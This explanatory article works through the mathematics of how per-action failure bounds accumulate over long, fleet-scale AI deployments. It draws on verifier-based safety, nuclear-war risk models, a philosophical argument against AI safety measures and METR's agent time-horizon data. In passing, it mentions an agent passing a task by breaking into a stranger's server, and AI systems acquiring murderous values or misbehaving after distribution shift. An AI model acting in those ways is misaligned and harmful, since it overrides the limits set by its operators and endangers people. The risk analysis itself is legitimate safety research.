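# How small failure probabilities add up over long AI deployments

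## What does a per-step risk bound promise over a whole deployment?

Many AI systems now work as agents that write and run code, send messages, move money and operate equipment. They may take thousands of these actions without a person approving each one. To judge whether such a system is safe enough, developers and regulators often ask for an upper limit on the chance that it causes serious harm. Engineers have long worked to limits of this kind for aircraft and nuclear power plants.

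A small limit on the risk of each action can still allow a large risk over a whole deployment. An action that goes wrong once in a billion times is very safe by everyday standards, but a deployment may contain billions of actions. If it is clear what the per-action limit covers, elementary probability is enough to work out the limit for the whole deployment.

### Terms

A step is one unit of exposure to risk. It may be an action, a query, or an episode (a whole task from start to finish), and anyone stating a bound has to specify which. A per-step bound is an upper limit on the probability that a single step causes a given failure, and the true probability may be far lower.

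The hazard at a step is the probability of failing at that step, given no earlier failure. A life table, for example, gives the chance of dying at 80 among people who reach 80, which is higher than a newborn's chance of dying at 80 because many newborns die younger. The lifetime failure probability is the probability of at least one failure during a deployment.

An irreversible failure is one that nobody can undo, so the first occurrence already counts as the loss. Publishing the recipe for a dangerous pathogen is irreversible, unlike billing a customer twice.

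### From one step to many

Suppose that every step fails with probability p and that the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one carries no information about the others. One step goes well with probability 1 − p, two steps with probability (1 − p)^2, and n steps with probability (1 − p)^n. The only alternative to no failure is at least one, so the lifetime failure probability is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

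For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p. That makes (1 − p)^n very nearly e^(−np), and the lifetime failure probability becomes approximately

1 − e^(−np).

The approximation depends only on the product of p and n, so taking ten times as many steps at a tenth of the risk per step doesn't change the result. When np equals 1, as with a one-in-a-million risk taken a million times, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

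The union bound, also known as Boole's inequality, is a cruder rule that doesn't require the steps to be independent. Under this rule, the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. If each of n steps has a failure probability of at most p, the lifetime failure probability is therefore at most np. To see why, imagine that each deployment gets a score of 1 if it contains any failure and 0 if it contains none. The score never exceeds the number of failures, so the average score cannot exceed the average number of failures. The average score is the lifetime failure probability, and the average number of failures is at most np because averages add up whether or not the steps influence one another.

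Dropping the assumption that steps are independent can make a real difference. Suppose a system is certain to fail on exactly one day of the year, with every day equally likely. Each day then has a 1/365 chance of failure. The formula for independent days gives a 63% chance of failure over the year, while the union bound gives the correct answer, 100%. The independent formula is too low because the hazard, meaning the chance of failure on a day given that all earlier days were safe, rises with each safe day and reaches certainty on 31 December. If a developer can show that the hazard never exceeds p, then 1 − (1 − p)^n is a valid upper bound even for dependent steps, because the chance of surviving n steps is always the product of the chances of surviving each step given survival of the earlier ones. It therefore matters whether a per-step bound covers the hazard or only the chance of failure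 at each step as calculated at the start.

### A fleet of a thousand copies

Suppose a fleet, meaning all the copies of one AI system under the same operator, has 1,000 copies that each take 10,000 actions a day. The fleet takes 10 million actions a day, or 3.65 billion a year. The developer has established that the probability of failure is at most one in a billion per action. The table shows the results if the true failure rate equals this bound and the actions are independent.

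| Exposure | Actions | Expected failures (np) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, one year | 3.65 million | 0.00365 | 0.36% |
| Fleet, one day | 10 million | 0.01 | 1% |
| Fleet, 30 days | 300 million | 0.3 | 26% |
| Fleet, 100 days | 1 billion | 1 | 63% |
| Fleet, one year | 3.65 billion | 3.65 | 97% |

Across all the copies, the chance of at least one failure passes one half by the seventieth day. Under the same specification, a customer who runs a single copy for a year has a risk of about one in 270, while the operator of all the copies is almost certain to see a failure.

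The 97% is the highest risk for the year that the bound allows if failures are independent, not a forecast. The true rate could be a thousand times below the bound, which would put the year's risk under 0.4%. Without independence, the union bound for the year is 3.65, which gives no information because no probability exceeds 1.

To hold the whole year's risk to 1%, the operator needs a bound of about 2.7 × 10^-12 per action (0.01 divided by 3.65 billion). That is 365 times stricter than one in a billion, because the original bound allows the fleet a 1% risk every day. Assuming independence gives almost the same requirement (2.75 × 10^-12). When the total risk is this small, the operator gains practically nothing from that assumption and may as well use the union bound.

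The chance of a failure during a deployment depends as much on what counts as a step as on the failure probability per step. If the developer's one in a billion applied to episodes of 100 actions each, the fleet's 3.65 billion actions a year would make up 36.5 million episodes, and the chance of at least one failure in a year would be 3.6%.

### The number of failures and the first failure

The last two columns of the table show the expected number of failures and the probability of at least one failure. Both are about 0.01 over one day, but they diverge over longer deployments. Over a year, the expected number of failures is 3.65, while the probability cannot exceed 1.

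For repairable failures, the expected number of failures is usually the most useful figure. If an agent deletes a file an average of 3.65 times a year, and the operator can restore it from a backup for $200 each time, the expected cost is $730 a year. The operator can budget for that, and it makes little difference when the first failure happens.

For an irreversible failure, this sum of expected failures has no clear meaning, because later failures add nothing to the loss caused by the first. Suppose two fleets each have an expected 3.65 failures a year. In the first, failures occur independently, and the chance of at least one is 97%. The second has a 1% chance of containing a shared flaw that would cause 365 failures, and otherwise it never fails. An operator who pays for repairs faces the same average bill with either fleet, though a bad year would be much more expensive with the second.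 An operator who cannot survive a single failure would much prefer the second, even though the expected number of failures is the same.

*Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT) on Aeronautical Weather-Hazard Decision Making* makes a similar case for pilots and controllers. It argues that when operators aim to avoid even a single event, such as a route crossing hazardous weather, they should see the probability that at least one will occur.

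### Bounds from a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of approaches that aim to bound risk by mathematical proof. These approaches have three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world outside it. A safety specification states, in the model's terms, which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification. The strongest certificate is a proof that no violation can occur. A certificate may instead give a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, meaning that the true probability is never above the bound. Both kinds hold only relative to the world model, so if the model is wrong, a violation could occur despite a proof of zero risk.

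A certificate of this second kind means little without a time span. "At most a 1% chance of violation" could refer to one output, a day of operation or the whole life of a fleet, and in the running example a 1% chance each day becomes a 97% chance of at least one violation in a year. Older branches of engineering tend to state the span. Dalrymple and colleagues, for example, compare bridges of the 1870s, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade, with later bridges, which failed at a rate of under 0.4% per decade. They also want society to be able to set its requirements as a yearly frequency of harmful events of a given size. Nobody can check a per-action bound against a yearly requirement without knowing how many actions will occur in the year.

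Risk still accumulates over a deployment when the proof is perfect, because the world model behind the proof can be wrong. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a specification that covers n steps and a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε per step. A system that provably satisfies the specification within the model will then satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This bound holds if errors are independent, or if the chance of an error at each step, given none before it, is at most ε. Otherwise, the union bound guarantees only 1 − nε. With ε at one in a billion and n at the fleet's 3.65 billion actions a year, the footnote's formula guarantees only a 2.6% chance of satisfying the specification for the whole year. The framework lets an operator shorten the period the guarantee must cover by shutting the system down after a fixed term unless the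 verifier clears it again.

### Per trip and per lifetime

People react differently to a per-step figure and a lifetime figure, even when both express the same risk. Seat belts are the classic example. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident probabilities and seat belt usage*, asked why so few American motorists wore them when most believed they were effective. They argued that people protect themselves more readily against probable losses than against improbable ones, however severe, and that a motorist who thinks one trip at a time sees a negligible risk. Each safe trip without a belt also rewards the driver for not wearing one.

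Slovic and colleagues estimated that about 1 in 3.5 million person-trips ended in a fatal accident and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. At some 800 trips a year, fifty years of driving makes 40,000 trips. Assuming independence, they used the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n and arrived at a lifetime probability of about 1% for death and 33% for at least one disabling injury. (The union bound for injury would be 40%.)

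They then randomly assigned 79 volunteers, mostly students, to read the probabilities either per trip or over a lifetime of 40,000 trips. In the per-trip group, 10% thought the information would change their use of belts, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear belts more. Support for a law requiring belts or air bags was 54% in the per-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group. After everyone had seen both versions, 80% found the lifetime argument more convincing.

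The experiment cannot separate the effect of the time span from the effect of the advice, because the per-trip group also read that belts were "just not necessary", while the lifetime group read that wearing them was "quite important". It also measured intentions, which Slovic and colleagues warned might not last or turn into behaviour.

A larger follow-up supported the warning. In a study for the US road safety agency, *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials for Increasing Use*, Schwalm and Slovic (1982) assigned 285 people to eight groups. Five groups received radio or television spots built around the lifetime odds of injury, "one out of three". The others saw a seat-belt film without the odds, a film about drunk driving, or nothing. A month later, 31% of the group with the heaviest exposure to the lifetime message reported wearing belts more often, compared with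 6% of those who had seen no message. For the four groups with ordinary exposure, the figure was 17%, which did not differ significantly from the 14% among people who had watched the drunk-driving film.

The researchers also had a parking attendant record who was wearing a seat belt. Observed use rose from 14.4% to 28.5% over the study, but the researchers could not attribute the increase to any particular message, and the largest rise was in the group that had seen no message. Schwalm and Slovic suspected that participants had noticed the attendant checking. Three years later, in Altman (1985), *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, Slovic called the campaign "one more flop" and supported laws making seat belts compulsory.

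There is little good evidence that a lifetime risk figure changes what drivers do, but better evidence that people can't reliably work out the figure themselves. De La Maza, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Cumulative Risk Perception from Judgments and Choices*, asked people to judge the risk of at least one flood over a long period. They found two clusters, one that severely underestimated the risk and one that moderately overestimated it. The average across both groups looks like mild underestimation, which describes almost nobody. However, *Narrative visualizations* (2025) points out that people who are given the accumulated figure find it somewhat implausible and begin to distrust the data behind it.

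## When does the probability of ever failing approach one?

With a constant risk per step, the chance of at least one failure approaches 100% as a deployment gets longer. But if the risk shrinks fast enough, a system can have a good chance of never failing, even if it runs forever and the risk never reaches zero.

### The sum of the hazards

Write h1, h2, h3 and so on for the hazards at successive steps, and suppose that these numbers do not depend on how the deployment goes. The chance of surviving n steps is the product

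(1 − h1)(1 − h2) ... (1 − hn),

and the chance of surviving forever is the limit of this product as n grows. If every hazard is below 1, the limit is above zero exactly when the hazards have a finite sum.

The chance of surviving a step with hazard h is 1 − h, which is never more than e^(−h), so the chance of surviving n steps is at most e^(−S), where S is the sum of the first n hazards. If S grows without limit, the chance of survival falls to zero. If the hazards have a finite sum, then from some step onwards the remaining hazards add up to less than one half, and by the union bound the system has a better than even chance of surviving all of those steps. It also has some chance of surviving the finite number of steps before that point, and multiplying the two gives a positive chance of surviving forever.

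Textbooks often treat the same question through the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, which concern an infinite sequence of events. If the probabilities of the events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of them happen, whether or not they are independent. If the sum is infinite and the events are independent, then with probability 1 infinitely many happen. A finite sum still allows one or more failures, which matters when a failure is irreversible, so the chance of no failure at all has to be calculated from the product.

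The table compares three systems, each with a 1% chance of failing at the first step. In one, the hazard stays at 0.01. In another, it falls to 0.01/t at step t, and in the third, it falls to 0.01/t².

| Steps | Hazard 0.01 | Hazard 0.01/t | Hazard 0.01/t² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 5.1% | 1.63% |
| 1 million | almost 100% | 13% | 1.64% |
| 1 billion | almost 100% | 19% | 1.64% |
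| No end | 100% | 100% | 1.64% |

The sum of 0.01/t² over all steps is about 0.0164, so the union bound alone keeps the total probability of failure below 1.7%. The sum of 0.01/t is infinite, which makes failure certain eventually, but the sum grows so slowly (logarithmically) that the chance of failure reaches one half only after about 7 × 10^29 steps. The fleet from the previous section, at 3.65 billion actions a year, would need more than ten billion times the age of the universe to take that many steps.

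A failure can therefore be certain to happen eventually and still not be worth worrying about. A constant hazard of 10^-15 also leads to certain failure, yet it gives that fleet less than a one in 200,000 chance of failing in a year. For a deployment with a planned end, the relevant figure is the sum of the hazards up to that end.

### Systems that can always fail

Real systems rarely follow a fixed schedule of hazards. They move between states in ways that are hard to predict, and some states are riskier than others. Failure is still certain in the long run if the chance of failing within some fixed number of steps is at least some fixed positive amount from every state the system can reach.

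Suppose an agent spends most of its time on harmless paperwork but has at least a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error in every stretch of 1,000 steps. It survives one stretch with probability at most 0.999999, and a million stretches (a billion steps) with probability at most 37%. Its chance of survival approaches zero as the number of stretches grows, even if the hazard is zero at 999 of every 1,000 steps. A system with a finite number of states and unchanging transition probabilities meets the same condition, for some stretch length and some minimum chance of failure above zero, if every working state has some route to failure.

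An even weaker condition is enough. In *Reflections on the extinction–explosion dichotomy*, Steel (2014) proves a lemma that he offers as a version of Murphy's law. The lemma assumes that, however long the system has survived, its chance of failing later is at least some fixed ε > 0. If F is the probability of ever failing and p is the probability of having failed by step n, then F is at least p + ε(1 − p). As n grows, p approaches F, so F must be at least F + ε(1 − F), which is possible only if F equals 1.

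The lemma implies that if a system could run forever and has a nonzero chance of never failing, its remaining risk must approach zero the longer it survives. A developer who plans to run a system indefinitely, and expects it to be as risky in its tenth year as in its first, must also expect it to fail eventually.

Steel states the result for animal populations. If a population of any given size always has at least some minimum chance, above zero, of eventually dying out, it either dies out or grows without limit. The minimum may be smaller for larger populations, so growth can make a population safer, but a population that cannot exceed a fixed size is certain to die out.

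### A hidden flaw

The stated per-step failure rate can stay the same while the remaining risk falls. Suppose a developer believes there is a 99% chance that a system is sound and will never fail, and a 1% chance that it has a hidden flaw. If it has the flaw, each step has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure. The average failure rate at the start is 1% of one in a million, or 10^-8 per step. The next table compares this system with one that fails independently at a known rate of 10^-8 per step.

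| Steps | Possible hidden flaw | Known rate of 10^-8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.63% | 1.0% |
| 10 million | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 100 million | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1 billion | 1.0% | over 99.99% |

The lifetime failure probability of the possibly flawed system levels off at 1%, because a sound system never fails. Each safe step lowers the probability that the system is flawed. After a million safe steps, that probability has fallen from 1% to 0.37%, and the hazard has fallen with it. After ten million, the hazard is below 10^-12. These hazards have a finite sum of about 0.01, so the example fits the general condition.

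It also shows why the second Borel–Cantelli result requires independence. Suppose each system were repaired after every failure and kept running. The probability of failure at each step, as calculated at the start, would then stay at 10^-8 forever. The sum of these probabilities would be infinite, yet 99% of such systems would never fail.

The 1% figure holds only if a sound system never fails. If a sound system fails at a rate of 10^-12 per step, failure is eventually certain, but over a billion steps this raises the probability of failure by only about 0.1 percentage points.

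With the known rate, the uncertainty comes from chance, as with the roll of a die (aleatory uncertainty). With the hidden flaw, most of it comes from the developer not knowing whether the system has the flaw (epistemic uncertainty). An average of 10^-8 doesn't distinguish the two, so a developer should report both the probability of a flaw and the failure rate if there is one. The probability of a flaw may be little more than a guess. Lohn (2026) points out in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that analysts with so little evidence can express uncertainty in other ways than a single probability.

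### Is the risk from advanced AI paid once or repeatedly?

People who worry that advanced AI could destroy humanity disagree about whether the danger arises once, when someone builds or switches on such a system, or recurs at every moment it runs. The total probability of catastrophe depends heavily on which view is right.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *The role of epistemic vs aleatory uncertainty in quantifying AI-Xrisk*, corrects its author's earlier argument about SketchyBot, an imaginary AI with a 5% chance of destroying the world if it runs for a month. The author had claimed that over five years the chance would be 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%, and that running many copies would multiply the risk in a similar way. According to the correction, this holds only if the whole 5% comes from chance within the system. In practice, such a figure also reflects ignorance about what kind of system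 SketchyBot is.

Critics replied that whether a risk grows over time doesn't depend on whether it comes from chance or ignorance. Suppose training randomly gives an AI good values with 95% probability and murderous ones with 5%, and this happens only once. If an AI with murderous values would attack within the first month, the risk of an attack is 5% after a month and still 5% after a decade, and running more copies of the same AI doesn't increase it.

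The chance of ever failing can grow with use even when an AI is deterministic, if nobody knows which questions it fails on. Suppose a well-meaning AI goes badly wrong on an unknown 1% of possible questions. Each new question is in effect a random draw from all possible questions, so after 100 varied questions, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

The critics are right. Whether the 5% compounds depends on how much we can learn from a safe month about the next one. The risk applies only once if one safe month shows that the rest will be safe, but the formula with 60 months holds if a safe month gives no information about the next. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) reaches a related conclusion about machine learning in general, that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more distinct quantities than two terms can cover.

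Much of the disagreement is about how AI systems go wrong. Those who think the risk comes only once argue that a powerful AI will tend to keep its values stable, because an agent whose goals change is less likely to achieve the goals it has now. If such a system is benign at the start, people can expect to live with it safely for a long time. Others doubt that a good start is enough. An AI that upgrades itself or designs a successor could make the same mistakes as its human developers. It may behave well for years until it meets a situation so unlike its training that it starts to behave badly and never recovers. If it chooses its actions partly at random, there may always be a tiny chance that it chooses a disastrous one. And even if the fatal mistake happens only once, during training, the harm may take years to appear, so a first year without visible harm is only weak evidence that the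 system is safe.

Experience with ordinary software suggests something in between. Engineers who run online services expect most trouble to come just after they switch on new hardware or release new code, then a long period of low risk. If the hazard falls towards zero fast enough, nearly all of the total risk comes early. If it levels off at a small positive value, failure is certain eventually, but the hazard may be so low that it hardly matters over the system's planned life.

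Some people who expect a roughly constant risk for every second an AI runs disagree about how to estimate it. One suggestion is to estimate the chance that the system ever becomes dangerous during its planned life, rather than a rate per second, since people have better intuitions about that chance. The argument for using a rate is that an operator may want to run a risky system for a limited time, and that risks far in the future leave time to prepare.

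Both sides can be right, because a risk that each AI model poses only once still recurs if developers keep releasing new models. If every new model had an independent 5% chance of fatal values, the chance that at least one of twenty models had them would be 64%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical model of how fast a lab should develop AI, includes both kinds of hazard. It compares them to the dangers of a mountain expedition, where each day spent high up carries a risk and so does each stretch climbed. A lab that stops building stronger models avoids the risk of climbing but still faces the daily risk at its current level of capability.

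### Is nuclear war inevitable?

The same dispute arose much earlier over nuclear weapons. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) traces it to the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow in 1960. The clearest mathematical statement came from Martin Hellman, a Stanford electrical engineer best known for co-inventing public-key cryptography.

Hellman (1985), in *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War*, described a world with two states, armed defence and global war. Before nuclear weapons, the world could return from global war, as it did in 1918 and 1945. Hellman argued that we must now treat global war as a state with no way back. If each year brings some chance of entering that state, he wrote, a third world war is "a mathematical certainty". He compared this to Russian roulette, where a player who never stops is certain to die.

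This is correct for a constant risk, but Hellman was wrong to add that it makes no difference whether the probability "varies with time". If the revolver has six chambers for the first pull and the number doubles for each pull after that, always with one bullet, every pull could kill the player, yet the chance of surviving forever is about 70%.

*The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) applies this case to war. It assumes that the yearly probability of war falls by a fixed proportion each year. The chance that war ever happens then stays below 1, however high the starting probability. The yearly probabilities add up to the starting probability divided by that proportion. If the risk starts at 1% a year and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the sum is 0.1 and the chance of war ever happening is about 9.5%. If it falls by only a hundredth of its value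 each year, the sum is 1 and the chance is about 63%.

Avenhaus and colleagues also found that the eventual probability of war goes back to 1 if the yearly percentage reductions in risk shrink at a constant rate. For example, if the risk starts at 1% a year and falls by 10% in the first year, 9% in the second, 8.1% in the third and so on, it never drops below about 0.36% a year. War is eventually certain if the yearly risk always stays above some fixed level greater than zero.

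So Hellman was right about any single reform. In a later essay, *Nuclear War*, he argued that halving the number of nuclear weapons would not change the inevitability of nuclear war. That is true if the risk halves once and then stays constant, but if the risk halved every year, nuclear war would no longer be inevitable.

Hellman's 1985 article adds a third state, a world beyond war, which can't lead back to armed defence or to global war. He presented it as the only means of survival, but it also undermines the claim that war is certain. If each year of armed defence brings a 1% chance of global war and a 3% chance of moving permanently beyond war, the probability that war ever comes is 1 in 4. The risk stays at 1% a year for as long as armed defence lasts, but armed defence eventually ends in one of these two ways.

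The mathematics doesn't show whether governments could cut the risk year after year or permanently end war. The record gives little reason to assume a steady decline in risk. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, estimated that the world had been pulling the trigger in nuclear Russian roulette once every fifteen years before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and was now doing so once a year.

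His later work also relies less on inevitability. He has put the risk of a full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year, within a range of roughly 0.3% to 3%. If the risk stayed constant for a century, the chance of war would be about 63%, with a range of 26% to 95%. A 2012 course handout, *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, shows what different yearly risks would mean over a century. These figures make a stronger case for action than the claim that war is inevitable, because they do not depend on the infinite future.

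### Can safety measures do harm if failure is certain?

If failure is bound to come, lowering the risk at each step only postpones it. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, use this idea to build an argument against AI safety measures. They begin with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks an onlooker for chalk. The onlooker should refuse, because the chalk will help her climb higher but cannot prevent the fall, which may then kill her instead of breaking a few bones.

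For AI, the argument has four premises:

- A safety failure is certain to happen. Cappelen and colleagues suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one expects the world to be.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
- Nobody should do something that they expect to make things go worse.

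Together, the premises imply that people should not make AI safer. The argument does not cover safety measures in general, since sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not obviously make them more dangerous over time. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a highly implausible conclusion, but they find it surprisingly hard to refute.

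The mathematics bears most directly on the premise that failure is certain. The main argument given for it is that every safety mechanism depends on fallible people, rules and devices, which puts a hard limit on its reliability. That limit keeps the hazard above some fixed positive level, which makes failure certain if exposure never ends, but not if people stop building more powerful systems and retire the dangerous ones, or if the danger is confined to a limited number of transitions.

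They also argue that safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, just as hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. This makes low hazards harder to reach, but not impossible. If each tenfold cut in the hazard took a hundred times the effort, effort would have to grow as the fourth power of time for the hazard to fall as 1/t². That is fast, but anything that grows exponentially, as AI capabilities might, would eventually outpace it. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if AI strengthens both safety and the capacity for harm, the balance between them will fluctuate, and one brief lapse could be catastrophic. Here too, the long-run risk depends on whether lapses become rare fast enough for their probabilities to have a finite sum.

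Doubt that failure is certain weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. Suppose that without chalk the climber is sure to have a small fall, and that with chalk she has a 90% chance of reaching the top safely and a 10% chance of a big fall. Giving her chalk is then worthwhile unless the big fall is more than ten times as bad as the small one. Cappelen and colleagues think the damage from AI may have no upper limit, in which case even a small chance of failure could outweigh the benefit.

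If the damage does have a limit, the second premise fails beyond it. A climber who is already high enough to die loses nothing by going higher, and she gains the time before the fall. Cappelen and colleagues accept in a footnote that if there is a maximum level of damage, their argument applies only up to that maximum. They doubt that AI has one, since an AI could do worse than kill everyone, for example by torturing people forever. However, someone who mainly fears human extinction has good reason to prefer that it happen later.

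Judging the outcome by the first failure alone can also mislead. Cappelen and colleagues consider a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If the village is saved, the first successful attack is fifteen times as deadly, but saving it is obviously right if the other attacks will happen anyway. They answer that nobody can be sure of an AI Armageddon, since a superintelligent AI might ignore humanity, and that an early disaster might make later ones less likely. This answer is consistent with certain failure only because what they count as a failure can be much less severe than Armageddon. It also depends on people learning from early disasters, yet elsewhere in the paper they argue that human institutions may learn too slowly to keep up with AI.

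Whether the third premise holds depends on the safety measure. A climber's chalk only delays her fall. Cappelen and colleagues concede that handles fixed to the rock would be different, because she can use them to climb and also grab them as she falls, so the fall may do less harm even from a greater height. A limit on how powerful AI may become would also keep delay from making failure worse, since a later failure would involve an AI no more powerful than an earlier one would. The same is true of monitoring a system whose abilities no longer change.

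They also object that measures that only reduce the damage may spread out the possible dates of failure. If damage rises steeply with time, the late failures then add more damage than the early ones avoid. For example, if damage equals the square of the year, a failure that is certain to come in year 10 does 100 units of damage, while an even chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 does 125 on average. They add that AI that seems safe will attract more funding and so become dangerous sooner. That is plausible, but they give no evidence of how large the effect is, so nobody can tell whether a given safety measure works more like chalk or more like handles.

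## How do AI failure rates change with longer runs and larger deployments?

Most data on how often AI agents fail come from assigned tasks, such as fixing a bug or training a small model. An agent fails if its work does not pass a test at the end. These tests don't measure harm. An agent can fail by giving up halfway, which hurts no one, or pass by breaking into a stranger's server to finish the job. But task failures are much easier to count than harmful acts, and researchers have enough of them to study how the chance of failure changes with task length.

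### A half-life for AI agents

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which a curve fitted to the model's results predicts success half the time. A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the work is, and the agent usually finishes it several times faster than a human would.

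In March 2025, Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR reported that the 50% horizon of leading models had been doubling every seven months. The best model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 15 minutes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model that could explain the gap. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a human would take. If H is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

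2^(−t/H).

H is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The hazard would be constant if each task were a long chain of similar subtasks, each with an independent chance of failure, and any single failure ruined the whole task. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that agents do fail this way and rarely recover from earlier mistakes. In the model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/70 and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, not far from the measured 15.

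A constant hazard fits human performance less well. Humans succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would then imply a success rate of only 0.4% on twelve-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%. (Ord's article gives the implied rate as 6.25%, which is too high for that half-life.)

### Hazards that fall during a task

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution. Engineers and medical statisticians often use this distribution for lifetimes. It adds one parameter, the shape k, to the constant-hazard model, and the chance of completing a task becomes

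2^(−(t/H)^k).

The hazard is constant if k is 1, rises if k is above 1, as it does for an ageing machine, and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates cluster around 0.6 for AI agents and are about 0.37 for humans. Ord was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have convinced him, since an extra parameter always improves the fit somewhat. Newer models have a lower hazard throughout, but k has barely changed over the years.

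The table gives the success rates that follow from each value of k.

| Task length relative to the 50% horizon | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 99.3% | 96% | 88% |
| 1/10 | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

If an agent and a human had the same 50% horizon but different values of k, the one with the lower k would be more reliable on very long tasks and less reliable on short ones. The hazard doesn't fall fast enough in either case for its sum over time to be finite, so the success rate still approaches zero as tasks get longer.

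The curves compare tasks of different lengths and do not record when in a run an agent went wrong, so they cannot show whether an agent becomes more dependable as it works. Ord had already pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent's hazard is constant within every task, with a half-life of ten hours on half of the tasks and one hour on the other half. In the first hour, 28% of attempts fail. Among attempts that survive ten hours, only 7% fail in the eleventh, because nearly all attempts at the hard tasks have failed by then.

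METR's results suggest that such differences between tasks are large. METR tested an agent running GPT-5, which has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, so if every run were an independent coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would have all successes or all failures. Much of the uncertainty behind the 50% figure is therefore about which tasks the agent can do.

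The hazard within one task is also a poor guide to failures across a deployment made up of many tasks. METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, since 1,000 workers could each solve one. An agent with a ten-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing one ten-hour task. If its hazard is constant, it also has a 50% chance of completing ten unrelated one-hour tasks without a failure. If its hazard falls during each task, with k at 0.6, that second chance is only 18%, because each new task starts again at the highest hazard. An operator whose fleet handles separate requests all year therefore cannot expect later requests to go better than early ones just because hazards fall within a task.

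### How long a task can an agent do with 99% reliability?

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

These are the task lengths at which an agent fails half the time. An operator who wants to leave an agent unattended would rather know the length at which it succeeds 99% of the time, and that estimate depends heavily on how one assumes the failure rate changes during a task. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the 99% horizon is about 23 minutes if the hazard rate is constant, but 84 seconds under a Weibull curve with a shape parameter k of 0.6.

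METR itself fits a log-logistic curve. The success rate on this curve is 1/(1 + (t/H)^b), where t is the task length, H is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply the rate falls. If b is 1, the 99% horizon would be 16 minutes, about twelve times as long as on the Weibull curve. But for tasks between a quarter of H and four times H, the two curves never differ by more than about six percentage points, so it is hard to tell them apart with an ordinary set of test results.

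With the values Hamilton fitted, the gap is even wider, and the Weibull 99% horizon is one twentieth of the log-logistic one. The log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better. Ord slightly favours the Weibull, which he finds more plausible before looking at the data, but thinks the bigger lesson may be that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one accurately would require many more very short tasks, which are harder to design and to time humans on. The result would also be much more sensitive to choices of method and to broken tasks. If a bug makes one task in a hundred impossible, even a perfect agent scores only 99%. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at very similar rates. If that is right, an operator could estimate how fast the 99% horizon is growing but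 would still not know its current length.

Even the 50% horizon is uncertain for the best models. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cited METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's task suite had too few very long tasks that the model could not do. The new suite has harder tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of METR's data by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried.

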